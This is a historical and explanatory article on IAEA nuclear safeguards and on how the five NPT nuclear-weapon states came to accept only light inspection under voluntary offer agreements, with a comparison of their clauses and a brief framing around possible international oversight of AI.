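# Voluntary offer agreements: why the nuclear powers are barely inspected, and whether an AI regime would spare its leading states

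## What nuclear safeguards check and whom they bind

Nuclear safeguards are the accounting, inspections and surveillance that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) requires most states to accept them. The treaty opened for signature in 1968, entered into force in 1970 and was extended indefinitely in 1995.

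The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China are exempt from that duty. They hold most of the world's weapon-usable material, and the agency inspects only what they choose to offer under "voluntary offer agreements". The arrangement now also interests designers of international oversight for artificial intelligence (AI), who often take the IAEA as a model. Two of the five exempt states, the United States and China, produce most of the leading AI systems.

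### The material that sets the pace

A nuclear explosive needs material whose atoms split when they absorb neutrons of any energy, so that a chain reaction can run through it. Weapons use plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% the isotope uranium-235. Neither occurs in nature in a usable amount. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, and raising that share requires an enrichment plant, typically rows of centrifuges that spin uranium gas at high speed. Plutonium forms in a reactor when uranium-238 captures neutrons, and a state must then separate it chemically from the spent fuel, a step called reprocessing.

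Those plants are the hard part of making a bomb. The IAEA estimates in its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) that a state with everything else built and tested would need only 7 to 10 days to turn plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into finished bomb components, or 3 to 12 months if it started from the low-enriched uranium that fuels power reactors. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or weapon material (Congressional Research Service, *Iran's Nuclear Program*, 2026). Safeguards therefore follow the material, because an inspector who looks only at buildings learns little about what a state intends to do with them.

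### Two classes of state

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "has manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device" before 1 January 1967. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state.

The definition depends on when a state first exploded a nuclear device, not on how many weapons it has today. A state that did so after the cutoff, as India did in 1974, could join the treaty only by giving up its weapons. An amendment could change the definition, but Article VIII gives each of the five nuclear-weapon states a veto over amendments.

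Article I binds the five nuclear-weapon states not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state make them. Article II binds every other party not to receive, make or acquire such weapons, and not to seek or accept help in making them.

Article III requires inspection for the second of these undertakings but not the first. Each non-nuclear-weapon state must accept IAEA safeguards on all the uranium, thorium and plutonium (ore is excluded) in all its peaceful nuclear activities. The article also binds the five, but as exporters, because no party may supply nuclear material or specialised nuclear equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless the material comes under safeguards.

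Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five nuclear-weapon states also must not spread nuclear weapons, and Article VI gives them, like all parties, a duty to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty provides no inspectors to check either obligation.

### Safeguards at one plant

Before any material arrives at a spent-fuel reprocessing plant in a non-nuclear-weapon state, for example, the state sends the agency the plant's design, including its layout, the route the material will follow and the operator's measuring methods. The agency uses this to divide the plant into "material balance areas", zones in which the operator can measure whatever enters, leaves or stays.

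Safeguards work starts with bookkeeping, most of which the state does. The operator records every transfer of nuclear material, and a national authority compiles the records and reports them to the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna. These records give the book inventory, the amount of material that should be in each zone at any moment.

About once a year the operator takes a physical inventory, measuring all the nuclear material on hand. Inspectors come then or shortly after. They check the operator's itemised list against what is in the plant, count and weigh containers, take radiation readings and send samples for laboratory analysis. They also test the operator's instruments, because a state could miscalibrate its scales to hide a loss.

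Between visits, the agency relies on seals and cameras. A seal shows whether somebody has opened a container but does not prevent them from doing so. More elaborate seals contain a battery-powered circuit that logs each opening. Seals and cameras are useful mostly because they save inspectors from measuring the contents again if the seal is intact and the footage shows nothing odd. A broken seal does not prove theft, so the agency remeasures the contents to check whether anything is missing.

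The agency publishes its conclusions for each state once a year. Some states have also signed an additional protocol, an agreement based on a 1997 model that gives inspectors more information and wider access so that they can look for undeclared activity. For these states the agency can eventually conclude that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For the rest it concludes only that the *declared* material did. Hiroshima for Peace reported in the early 2020s that 72 countries had the conclusion covering all material, 60 had a protocol but were still under evaluation, and 45 had no protocol in force.

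### How much, and how soon

Inspectors cannot account for every gram of nuclear material, so the agency uses a threshold called a significant quantity. This is the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making one nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of contained uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. These figures allow for processing losses, so they are not critical masses. For low-enriched uranium the threshold is 75 kg of contained uranium-235, because the material would first need further enrichment.

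The arithmetic of one plant shows why the unit is awkward to police. The agency's basic sum is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (opening inventory + receipts − shipments) − closing inventory

Suppose a reprocessing plant starts the year with 20 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg in spent fuel, ships 790 kg and finds 27 kg at the year-end count. By its records, it should have 30 kg, so 3 kg is unaccounted for.

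The 3 kg gap is probably insignificant. At a reactor the gap should be zero, because the fuel comes in assemblies that can be counted. A plant that handles liquids and powders always has a gap, because every measurement carries some error and some material sticks to the pipes. The IAEA expects a plutonium reprocessing plant's material balance to have an uncertainty of about 1% (one standard deviation). On 800 kg that is 8 kg, so the gap is well within it.

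But 8 kg is also one significant quantity, or one bomb's worth. If the agency sets its alarm to sound in one year out of twenty at a plant where nothing has been taken, the alarm sounds when about 13 kg appears to be missing. A state that took 8 kg would then have roughly a one-in-four chance of setting it off. About 26 kg would have to go missing for the agency to be 95% sure of an alarm.

One remedy is to close the balance more often. Over a month the same plant handles about 67 kg, so the error shrinks to under 1 kg (ignoring the difficulty of measuring what is still in the pipes), and a sudden loss of 8 kg stands out. A thief can respond by taking a little each month, which the agency calls protracted diversion. This is a large part of why accounting needs the seals and cameras.

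Frequency also matters for a second reason, which is that detection after the bomb exists is of little use. The agency therefore plans its inspections around how long each kind of material would take to convert:

| Starting material | Estimated time to finished metal components |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of either, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks |
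| Either material still in spent fuel | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months |

The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* gives the objective of safeguards in non-nuclear-weapon states as the timely detection of any diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material to weapons or to unknown purposes, and deterrence through the risk of early detection. Inspectors can deter diversion without being certain to detect it. A one-in-four chance of exposure, for example, may be enough to worry a government.

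### A test of a promise

The location of dangerous material is not the starting point for deciding whose material is inspected.

Article III gives safeguards the "exclusive purpose" of verifying that a state is fulfilling its obligations under the treaty. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024), in their account of how the safeguards system evolved, likewise put a state's undertakings first among the system's principal components. Safeguards test whether a state that promised not to make nuclear weapons is breaking that promise, so they have nothing to test in a state that made no such promise.

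Once a state has promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, the amount and type of nuclear material it holds determine how often inspectors come, as the conversion times show. They do not determine which states must accept inspections. Eight kilograms of separated plutonium in a civilian store in a non-nuclear-weapon state is a significant quantity that inspectors must be able to account for, while tonnes of it in an American or Russian weapons stockpile are outside the system.

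The inspections closely follow the wording of the promise. Non-nuclear-weapon states promised not to make nuclear explosives, which is narrower than a promise to avoid all military uses. So a state may take material out of safeguards to fuel a submarine reactor, for instance, if it makes an arrangement with the agency and confirms that none of the material will go into explosives.

In practice, the agency's effort also rises with suspicion, although its formal method makes no judgement about a state's intentions. Its planners map the technical routes by which the state could obtain one significant quantity. But when inspectors found undeclared material and activities in some states in the early 1990s, the agency responded with the additional protocol.

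Iran's case shows what can follow when a state comes under suspicion. Iran ratified the NPT in 1970 and concluded its safeguards agreement in 1974. The Congressional Research Service recounts that the agency began investigating allegations of secret nuclear work in 2002. The agency's board found Iran in noncompliance in 2005, and the United Nations Security Council then passed six resolutions on the matter. The board found Iran in noncompliance again in June 2025. The agency has done almost no safeguards work there since the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The charge against Iran has been that it concealed things it had undertaken to declare. The five nuclear powers cannot face such a charge, because Article II, the NPT's promise not to make nuclear weapons, does not apply to them. France, for example, would not be breaking that promise if it moved plutonium from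 a civilian store into a warhead.

### Three kinds of agreement

The IAEA inspects states under agreements they sign with it, alone or in a group, rather than under the treaty itself. It distinguishes three kinds of agreement, as follows.

| Agreement | States | What it covers | What the agency tries to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive safeguards agreement | Non-nuclear-weapon states | All nuclear material in all peaceful activities, declared or not | Diversion of declared material; undeclared production at declared sites; undeclared material or activity anywhere in the state |
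| Item-specific agreement | India, Israel and Pakistan, all outside the NPT | Only the material, equipment and facilities on a list | Diversion or misuse of the listed items |
| Voluntary offer agreement | The five nuclear-weapon states | Civilian material in facilities that the agency selects from the state's own list | Withdrawal of material from those facilities, except as the agreement allows |

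Comprehensive agreements are by far the most common type of safeguards agreement. By the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's count, 184 of the world's 188 states without nuclear weapons had one in force at the end of 2024, and 137 of those also had an additional protocol. The four states without a comprehensive agreement in force were Equatorial Guinea, Guinea, Somalia and South Sudan.

Item-specific agreements usually arise from trade, when a supplier sells a reactor or fuel on condition that the agency monitors it. Within their narrow scope, they are stricter than comprehensive agreements because the buyer may not use the listed items for any military purpose, including submarine propulsion.

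Under a voluntary offer agreement, the agency's stated objective is to detect improper *withdrawal* of material from safeguards rather than "diversion", and each agreement permits some withdrawals. The annual conclusions reflect this. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the agency concluded for 2024 that material under safeguards in the five nuclear-weapon states had either remained in peaceful activities or been withdrawn as the agreements permit.

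The treaty does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept inspection, and the IAEA's explanation for why they do is mainly commercial. Non-nuclear-weapon states feared that inspection would put their civilian nuclear industries at a disadvantage against competitors exempt from it, and the offers that began in 1967 were meant to allay that fear.

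## How the nuclear powers came to offer inspection, 1957 to 1968

Before the NPT, inspection covered only parts of a country's nuclear industry. From 1957, IAEA inspectors tracked particular goods. If a country bought one reactor under safeguards, then built a second itself and ran it on its own uranium, the inspectors had no right to enter the second.

For many years after 1957, nobody seriously proposed safeguards for countries that already had the bomb, according to Arms Control Wonk's *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy* (2013), which relies here on David Fischer's history of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The United States did open some of its own reactors to the agency in the early 1960s, among them the Yankee power reactor in Massachusetts. Everybody already knew the country was making weapons, so the visits were useful as a demonstration rather than as a check. In March 1967 William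 Foster, director of the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told West Germany's science minister that inspecting Yankee took two men two days.

Foster's remark comes from Robert Lambert's once-secret history of the negotiations, published in the U.S. Department of State's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration* (2018). Lambert wrote for the disarmament agency and tends to treat other governments' objections as obstacles, but he reports them in detail and is frank about the quarrels within the U.S. government.

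By 1967 the American government wanted inspectors to cover whole countries. In January it told its allies that a non-proliferation treaty was "the only foreseeable chance" to bring both imported and home-built plants under safeguards before many countries had large quantities of plutonium. The plan was ambitious, since the IAEA had only 12 inspectors by Foster's count in March.

### The blank article

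Governments negotiated the treaty in Geneva, in the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee, which the United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired. France never took its seat, and China was not a member. The basic bargain dated from 1961, when the United Nations General Assembly unanimously backed an Irish resolution that nuclear states should not hand over their weapons and other states should not make any.

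Washington cared more than Moscow about adding inspection to this bargain. In February 1967 the Soviet co-chairman, Alexei Roshchin, said his government would still accept a treaty with no safeguards at all. The Americans thought they could not accept one, and Senator John Pastore, a leading member of the congressional committee on atomic energy, doubted that the Senate would approve it. Lord Chalfont, the British minister who dealt with disarmament, described both governments' positions to his colleagues in London in the same way.

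The Soviet Union insisted that any safeguards in the treaty be the IAEA's, but it would not accept them at home. When the American offer came in December, *Nuclear Treaty Appeals* (1967), a report in the New Zealand newspaper *Press*, noted that Moscow had consistently refused to let foreign inspectors onto its territory to police atomic controls. The draft treaty never required Moscow to admit them, because only states without nuclear weapons had to accept safeguards.

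The demand for IAEA safeguards conflicted with the role of Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, whose members were Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany. Euratom had its own inspectors. It also legally owned all the fissionable material that its members used for peaceful purposes, and at four of its sites even officials of the host country needed its consent to inspect. The West Germans regarded Euratom as one of the foundations of a united Europe. Soviet diplomats described its system of allies checking one another as "self-inspection".

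In late January 1967 the United States showed its allies a compromise article under which each non-nuclear-weapon state would accept IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities "as soon as practicable", which would give Euratom time to adjust. West Germany's disarmament commissioner replied that it would be better to have no safeguards article. On 15 February, after the Euratom countries said they needed more time, the United States told its allies that it would present the draft treaty with the safeguards article left blank.

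Roshchin, the Soviet co-chairman, at first refused to ask Moscow to approve an incomplete draft. A month later he asked whether the Americans were still willing to leave Article III blank, but by then Foster, his American counterpart, worried that this would take the pressure off the allies. The two men presented a draft on 24 August 1967 with that article blank.

### What the allies objected to

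West Germany feared that inspectors would steal industrial secrets. In February the American ambassador in Bonn expected the Germans to raise the danger of spying by inspectors from Eastern Europe. The foreign minister, Willy Brandt, discussed the risk of industrial espionage with Foster in March. According to the introduction to the Wilson Center's *Defence And Oversea Policy Committee* (1968), British diplomats also met fears in the Euratom capitals that inspectors from the nuclear-weapon states might spy for commercial ends.

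Foster answered that a host country could object to the nationalities on an inspection team, that inspectors needed to follow only the nuclear material, and that research might eventually automate much of the work. Japan, whose industry disliked the agency's existing rules, also wanted inspectors to follow only the material, and worried that the treaty would make those rules permanent. An American offer could do little about these concerns. Inspectors in an American plant would not make a German plant's secrets safer, although their presence might suggest that American owners did not think the risk very great.

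The complaint about cost was mainly about double inspection. Euratom officials thought it unrealistic to expect their members to keep paying for a regional system once they had also accepted the IAEA's. Brandt told the Americans in October that his government would not accept "double controls". Opening American reactors to inspection would not have saved Euratom any money. The remedy was instead to have the IAEA verify Euratom's work rather than repeat it, and most of the autumn's drafting went into wording this.

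The offer was aimed more directly at the fear of losing business. Canada, which had no quarrel about Euratom, said in late February that it might be at a commercial disadvantage if it accepted IAEA inspection and its competitors did not. It added that it might be satisfied if the United States and Britain accepted inspection too. The Italians worried about France, which would not sign. In September a senior Italian diplomat, Roberto Gaja, predicted that France might escape Euratom's controls and attract nuclear investment away from its neighbours. American officials doubted that investors would behave this way, but they could not offer inspection on France's behalf.

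The Germans also worried that the nuclear powers could gain commercially from the industrial "spin-off" of their weapons programmes. The disarmament agency gave them information to show that such benefits had been small. Inspecting civil plants could not have removed this advantage, since it came from military programmes, which no American official proposed to open to inspection.

Italy complained most bluntly about status. Its ambassador told Secretary of State Dean Rusk on 7 February that the treaty could make Italy permanently inferior, especially if the nuclear powers did not gradually disarm. Gaja later argued that the Italian constitution prohibited treaties that imposed obligations without an adequate return. Japan's ambassador in Geneva said of the treaty's amendment rules that his country's historic phobia about "unequal" treaties matched its concern about nuclear weapons. Sweden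 wanted the same safeguards for every state, and India said that requiring them only of states without nuclear weapons was discriminatory.

Rusk told the Italians that they seemed to be rejecting non-proliferation itself if their aim was to end discrimination between nuclear and non-nuclear countries. He had a point, since a treaty that lets five states keep a weapon and forbids it to everyone else is unequal by design. But the objectors could still ask why the inequality had to extend to power stations, and Brandt made this argument in his October letter. He accepted that the treaty would divide states into two groups "for the time being" but saw no need to add controls on the peaceful industry of only one group.

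### An offer in reserve

The American offer began as a way to win the allies' acceptance of Article III. On 21 February 1967, the day the Geneva session opened, the disarmament agency proposed to Rusk and other senior officials, including the defence secretary, that the United States invite the IAEA to inspect its peaceful nuclear activities. Foster's deputy, Adrian Fisher, took the idea to Congress, where Pastore and Representative Chet Holifield agreed to it. On 17 March Fisher told the West German ambassador that Washington would consider making such an offer if Bonn thought it useful.

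Within a week the Americans asked Britain to join them, and they explained the intended limits in response to British questions. The United States would exclude facilities only for military and security reasons, but it would also withhold its uranium enrichment plants, because it did not want inspectors to spread knowledge of the technology.

The exclusion of enrichment undercut the promise of equal treatment. That same month the Italian government asked Washington, on behalf of its nuclear scientists, whether the European countries could build a uranium separation plant together. Washington answered that they could if they put it under the treaty's safeguards. A European enrichment plant would therefore have had to admit inspectors, while the American plants it would have competed with would not.

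The United States otherwise gave up little. It had already opened some reactors to inspection without trouble, as Foster reminded Brandt, and it never offered to open its military programme. In return it hoped that the allies would sign the treaty and that the Senate would accept it. The disarmament agency also hoped for a longer-term benefit. It argued in December that worldwide safeguards would put the Soviet Union under pressure to accept inspection itself.

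The allies knew of the Anglo-American offer before it became public at the end of the year. On 13 September, at a meeting of the North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing body, the West German ambassador called a new Soviet draft of Article III discriminatory. He found it more objectionable than the American draft, partly because the offer softened the American one. Canada's representative was ready to reconsider his country's objections if Britain and the United States made their offer publicly.

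### The autumn deadlock

On 1 September Roshchin proposed the Soviet draft, an article that let states make their agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States". This wording would let Euratom negotiate without the treaty having to name it. Foster told Washington that the wording was the best compromise the Americans could reach with the Soviets.

West Germany and Italy disagreed, because the draft did not plainly say that Euratom would carry out the inspections and the IAEA would verify them. It also set a deadline of about two years for the talks, and the Italians suspected that the IAEA's own safeguards would apply automatically if the talks ran over. The U.S. Department of State (2018) has released the part of Lambert's history that covers these months, and much of it concerns the word order of a single sentence.

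Brandt's letter to Rusk on 13 October is the clearest statement of what the Germans had given up. He wrote that they had first asked for safeguards on all states, then dropped this and asked for the treaty to establish a principle of non-discrimination in peaceful uses, which they also dropped because of the Soviet attitude. They would settle for an arrangement in which the United States and Britain accepted controls voluntarily and Euratom's controls continued to bind France. The West Germans had therefore accepted the substance of the offer seven weeks before President Johnson announced it. They already saw it as something given in return for a concession, which may be why it changed so little when it came.

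Italy's representative told the North Atlantic Council on 10 October that his government still felt strongly about discrimination and was not content with the Anglo-American offer.

On 2 November Fisher gave Roshchin a text under which each non-nuclear-weapon state would accept safeguards "as set forth in an agreement to be negotiated and concluded with the ...". The Soviet Union wanted the sentence to name IAEA safeguards as a single system for everyone. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, complained that the Euratom countries were trying to evade honest verification and said his government did not like verification "en famille". One of Foster's staff had already told a Soviet delegate that the Soviet Union could hardly insist on IAEA safeguards for others when it refused all controls itself.

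By late November the Americans had asked their allies to choose among three versions of the sentence. British officials thought the American and Soviet wordings differed mostly in presentation and that an extra comma might help. Washington decided to make its offer public before all the allies had replied.

### The offers of December 1967

On 2 December 1967, the 25th anniversary of the first controlled nuclear chain reaction, Johnson said that the United States was not asking any country to accept safeguards that it was unwilling to accept itself. When safeguards came into force under the treaty, the United States would permit the IAEA to apply them to all nuclear activities in the country, "excluding only those with direct national security significance". The Press reported that he meant both governmental and private activities.

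The offer allowed the agency to inspect a great deal, but its other terms were vague. It took effect only once other states were under treaty safeguards. It permitted inspections but did not commit the agency to carry any out, and it did not say who would decide what had national security significance, so in practice the United States would decide. Johnson also did not mention enrichment plants. The Americans had told London they were holding these back because of the spread of technology, and it was open to argument whether this counted as direct national security significance.

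According to the same report, the offer covered more than 80 reactors, and "reliable sources" expected it to leave out only six, all in military establishments. These figures count only reactors, not enrichment and reprocessing plants, which matter most for making a bomb. The report's claim that Johnson had taken diplomats by surprise cannot be true of the NATO allies, who had been discussing the offer for months.

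Britain followed two days later. Frederick Mulley, minister of state at the Foreign Office, told the House of Commons that once the treaty's safeguards were in effect in non-nuclear-weapon states, Britain would offer an opportunity to apply similar ones at home, "subject to exclusions for national security reasons only". In the exchange recorded in Hansard (1967), the record of parliamentary debates, Eldon Griffiths, a Conservative member, pointed out that Johnson had named about 80 reactors and asked for a British list. Mulley said this would have to come later. He thought France was unlikely to do the same, and he could give no assurance about the Soviet Union or China.

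Mulley presented the offer as a way to help the Geneva talks, and pointed out that Britain had already placed one civil plant under the IAEA. The government also wanted the dispute over Article III settled because it hoped to join the European Economic Community and Euratom, although President de Gaulle of France had vetoed its application in November. George Brown, the foreign secretary, told the cabinet's defence and overseas committee that the dispute was "particularly awkward for us as potential members", according to the commentary accompanying a Foreign Office (1968) paper. Britain needed Soviet agreement to a treaty and the Euratom countries' agreement to its membership, and it risked little with either side by offering its own plants for inspection.

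### Why the offer stayed out of the treaty

An article binding the nuclear powers to accept inspection would have needed Soviet agreement, because the two co-chairmen had to present a common text. An American official told Gaja in September that the Soviets would not accept safeguards and that insisting on them would block Article III. Johnson and Mulley could each make a promise without asking Moscow, but for the same reason their promises bound nobody else.

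France was the other difficulty. In November the West Germans proposed a reciprocity rule under which states that refused safeguards would not share in the rights that went with them. Fisher advised Rusk that the Soviets would find this clearly unacceptable and the French would see it as a provocation.

The Germans also proposed a smaller change that would have made the text somewhat more equal. The draft's export rule covered only supplies to non-nuclear-weapon states. An October draft from Bonn removed that limit, which would have put peaceful trade between the nuclear powers under safeguards too. The American text of 2 November restored the limit.

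American negotiators were also reluctant to draw attention to the exemption. In September their delegation in Geneva considered a clause to make clear that treaty safeguards would not apply inside a nuclear-weapon state such as France, but decided against it because it would raise awkward questions about uninspected activities in such states. Leaving inspection of the five out of the treaty let the drafters avoid both imposing a duty that Moscow would reject and stating explicitly that no such duty existed.

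### What the offer changed

The first reactions were warm. The Italian president, Giuseppe Saragat, welcomed Johnson's announcement at once, and Brandt called it "a significant step in the direction of equality and mutuality of controls". The German chancellor, Kurt Kiesinger, wrote to Johnson that the Soviet Union could not be expected to follow the American example, and asked only that it accept IAEA verification of Euratom's safeguards. Fisher hoped the goodwill would carry over to the North Atlantic Council meeting on 6 December.

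It had little effect. At that meeting the German ambassador said that only the text of 2 November seemed to offer a chance of an agreement between Euratom and the IAEA, and he asked for further assurances, including that safeguards be "reciprocal and non-discriminatory". The Italian representative could not support any of the three versions. The U.S. Department of State history treats the outcome as an impasse, and the Geneva session ended that month without an Article III.

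Some officials in Washington now wanted to drop mandatory safeguards. Philip Farley, a deputy assistant secretary of state, argued that Article III added little assurance, because it covered declared facilities and a determined state could hide its work or leave the treaty. He also found it incongruous for two nuclear powers to hold up a treaty over inspections that neither needed for its own security. The disarmament agency replied that many states did need them to trust their neighbours, citing Egypt's suspicions of Israel. It added that the president had now made a public offer, which was a reason not to retreat.

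The co-chairmen presented a complete draft on 18 January 1968. Article III of the final treaty opens with the American wording of 2 November almost word for word, including the agreement "to be negotiated and concluded" that had mattered so much to Euratom. The timing suggests that the dispute was mainly about this sentence. Johnson's offer to open American reactors to inspection may have made it easier for the allies to sign, but it did not address the main obstacle in December, which was the Soviet objection to the wording.

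The offer met part of the commercial complaint. An American or British power company would in principle have to open its reactors and records to the same inspectors as a German or Canadian one, which is close to what Canada had asked for. How equal the burden became would depend on how often the inspectors came, and they might not come often, since the agency was small and the treaty's drafters were not worried about material in American reactors. France, the competitor that most troubled Italy, had offered nothing.

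The offers did not change the legal inequality between nuclear and non-nuclear states. The United States could still move plutonium from a civil plant into a bomb without breaking the treaty. At most, it would go against the spirit of Johnson's speech. A government that felt cheated by the American or British offer could not invoke Article III, because the article did not require either country to accept inspection. When the treaty opened for signature in July 1968, the American undertaking still rested on Johnson's address and the British one on Mulley's statement to the Commons.

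## What the five agreements say, 1970 to 1989

When the NPT entered into force in March 1970, nobody had settled what inspectors could do under it. Article III required each non-nuclear-weapon state to conclude an agreement with the IAEA but did not set the terms. The agency's board of governors set up a Safeguards Committee to write them. Nearly 50 governments took part, according to the introductory history in *Agreement Between The United States of America*, the edition of the U.S. agreement published by the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation. The committee had finished by March 1971. The agency still uses its text, INFCIRC/153, as the model for agreements with non-nuclear-weapon states, and the negotiators of the nuclear powers' agreements reused much of it.

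### The bargain behind INFCIRC/153

Non-nuclear-weapon states accepted full inspection in return for limits on the inspectors. The agency's statute gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data", which West Germany and Japan thought was more than the job required. Under INFCIRC/153, inspectors on routine visits may go only to "strategic points", places agreed in advance where they can measure or watch nuclear material as it passes. This is close to what Japan had asked for in 1967.

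Other limits protect industrial secrets and the operator's time. The agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs. A state may insist that inspectors read its most sensitive drawings on its own premises rather than take copies to Vienna. It may also ask for a special material balance area around a commercially sensitive step, so that the accounts cover only what goes in and comes out. It may reject individual inspectors, although the board can consider the matter if repeated refusals impede inspections.

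The committee also set a formula that limits routine inspection, and the IAEA's *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2021), the current British text, repeats it. The formula measures nuclear material in "effective kilograms". A kilogram of plutonium counts as one. Uranium enriched to 1% or more counts as its weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of its enrichment, so a tonne of 4% reactor fuel counts as only 1.6. In the table, E is the plant's stock or yearly throughput in effective kilograms, whichever is larger.

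| Facility | Most person-days of routine inspection a year |
|---|---|
| Reactor or sealed store | 50 |
| Plant handling plutonium or uranium enriched above 5% | 30 × √E, or 450 if that is more |
| Any other plant | 100 + 0.4 × E |

A facility with 5 effective kilograms or less gets at most one routine inspection a year. A reprocessing plant that handles 800 kg of plutonium a year could receive about 850 person-days of inspection, enough to keep two inspectors there every day. The maximum rises with the square root of the amount of material, so a plant four times as large could receive only twice as many person-days, which suited states that were planning big plants.

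The committee struggled to agree on who would pay for the extra inspections, and the American and British offers made this harder. Under the two offers, as many facilities were eligible for inspection as there were in all the non-nuclear-weapon states combined. Inspecting every eligible facility would have doubled the agency's safeguards budget.

Australia and several other non-nuclear-weapon states proposed a cheaper arrangement. The agency would fully inspect only those American and British facilities that were of advanced design or sensitive in international competition, and it could do less at the rest. Italy, Japan and West Germany endorsed the proposal. Much of their complaint in 1967 had been commercial, and inspecting an ageing American reactor would do little to help a German manufacturer. They would also have had to share the cost of fuller inspections. Light inspection of the nuclear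 powers was therefore partly chosen by states that had no exemption themselves.

Australia and others still wanted every eligible facility to carry some of the burden. They suggested that facilities without regular inspections should at least send the agency their designs and accounts, but the agency feared that the paperwork would overwhelm its staff. The eventual solution was a protocol to the American agreement. The protocol lets the agency name any eligible facility it has not selected for inspection and require design information, records and accounting reports from it. Inspectors may visit these facilities to check the design, but they do not inspect them routinely.

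### Five signatures in twelve years

| State | Signed | In force | In the NPT when it signed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 6 September 1976 | 14 August 1978 | Yes |
| United States | 18 November 1977 | 9 December 1980 | Yes |
| France | 27 July 1978 | 12 September 1981 | No |
| Soviet Union | 21 February 1985 | 10 June 1985 | Yes |
| China | 20 September 1988 | 18 September 1989 | No |

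Britain was the first nuclear-weapon state to conclude such an agreement, according to *BREXATOM* (2019), a research paper on Britain's departure from Euratom. The British and American agreements came when they did because the offers of 1967 were to take effect only once other states were under treaty safeguards. West Germany and Italy did not ratify the NPT until May 1975, and Japan followed in June 1976. The IAEA's board took up the American agreement in September 1976, the same month Britain signed its own.

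Euratom was a party to the British agreement because Britain had joined it in 1973 and Euratom inspectors already covered British civil plants. In a parliamentary answer recorded in Hansard (1983), the minister John Moore described the offer as covering all civil nuclear material. The European Commission's *Draft Council Decision Approving the Subsidiary Arrangements* (1979) shows that the detailed procedures for carrying out the agreement still awaited approval in October 1979, more than a year after it took effect.

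The Senate received the American agreement in February 1978 and consented to it unanimously in July 1980. Before the agency's board approved the text, the director general had told the board that inspectors would follow Australia's criteria in choosing American facilities and would avoid discriminating among American firms.

France had told American diplomats during the NPT negotiations that it would not accept IAEA safeguards on its own facilities, although it did not mind if other nuclear powers did. Ten years later, the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(1977)519* (1977) records that the French government had agreed in principle to negotiate, provided the text took account of its special situation as a military nuclear power. By then Britain had signed, and France may not have wanted to be the only Western nuclear power without an agreement. France was still outside the NPT, so the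 preamble to its agreement cites the British agreement but not the treaty, and gives the aim of encouraging more states to accept safeguards. The government put the agreement to parliament only in October 1980, in the bill published as the French Senate's *Projet de loi autorisant l'approbation d'un Accord* (1980).

The Soviet Union, which had refused all inspection at home in 1967, signed its agreement in 1985. The preamble in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement of 21 February 1985* (1985) calls the offer "an act of good will" and limits it to "several nuclear power stations and nuclear research reactors". Unlike the British and American preambles, it does not mention commercial disadvantage, which is unsurprising because the complaints of 1967 had been about Western competitors. The agreement took effect eleven weeks before the NPT's third review conference, and Moscow probably wanted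 to be able to cite it there.

China joined the IAEA only in 1984. In September 1985 its delegate, Zhou Ping, told the agency's general conference that China would place "some of its civilian nuclear installations" under safeguards "at an appropriate time", without saying which, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection*. President Reagan had sent Congress an agreement on nuclear trade with China two months earlier, so Beijing had a reason to look like a responsible customer. Indonesia's delegate told the United Nations General Assembly that the Soviet and Chinese moves affirmed the two countries' confidence in the agency's safeguards. China signed its agreement on 20 September 1988, and it entered into force on 18 September 1989, according to the IAEA's *Accord du 20 septembre 1988 entre la République populaire de Chine* (1989).

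### The clauses side by side

The table compares the first four agreements. The British column follows the text in force since the end of 2020. Its clause on scope is identical to the original clause, which the UK government's *Euratom Exit Factsheet* (2017) quotes. The French column follows the IAEA's *Texte de l'Accord conclu le 27 juillet 1978* (1981).

| Clause | United Kingdom | United States | France | Soviet Union |
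|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material in scope | All nuclear material in facilities or parts of them, apart from national security exclusions | All nuclear material in all facilities, apart from national security exclusions | Only material that France designates | All nuclear material in peaceful facilities that the Soviet Union designates |
| Wording of the national security exclusion | "subject to exclusions for national security reasons only" | "activities with direct national security significance" | None | None |
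| Who lists the eligible facilities | The United Kingdom | The United States | France | The Soviet Union |
| Must the agency inspect? | It has a "right and obligation" at the facilities it selects, with no minimum number | It has a right at the facilities it selects, with no minimum number | As for the United Kingdom | As for the United States |
| Reports on listed facilities not selected | Design information and accounting reports | None, unless the agency names the facility under the protocol | Design information and accounting reports | None |
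| Withdrawing material | Advance notice, for national security reasons | Advance notice, no reason required | Advance notice, no reason required | Advance notice except in exceptional circumstances, no reason required |
| Taking a selected facility off the list | Advance notice, for national security reasons | Advance notice except in exceptional circumstances, no reason required | Notice, no reason required | Advance notice except in exceptional circumstances, no reason required |
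| Disputes | Binding arbitration | Binding arbitration | Binding arbitration | Arbitration only if both sides agree |

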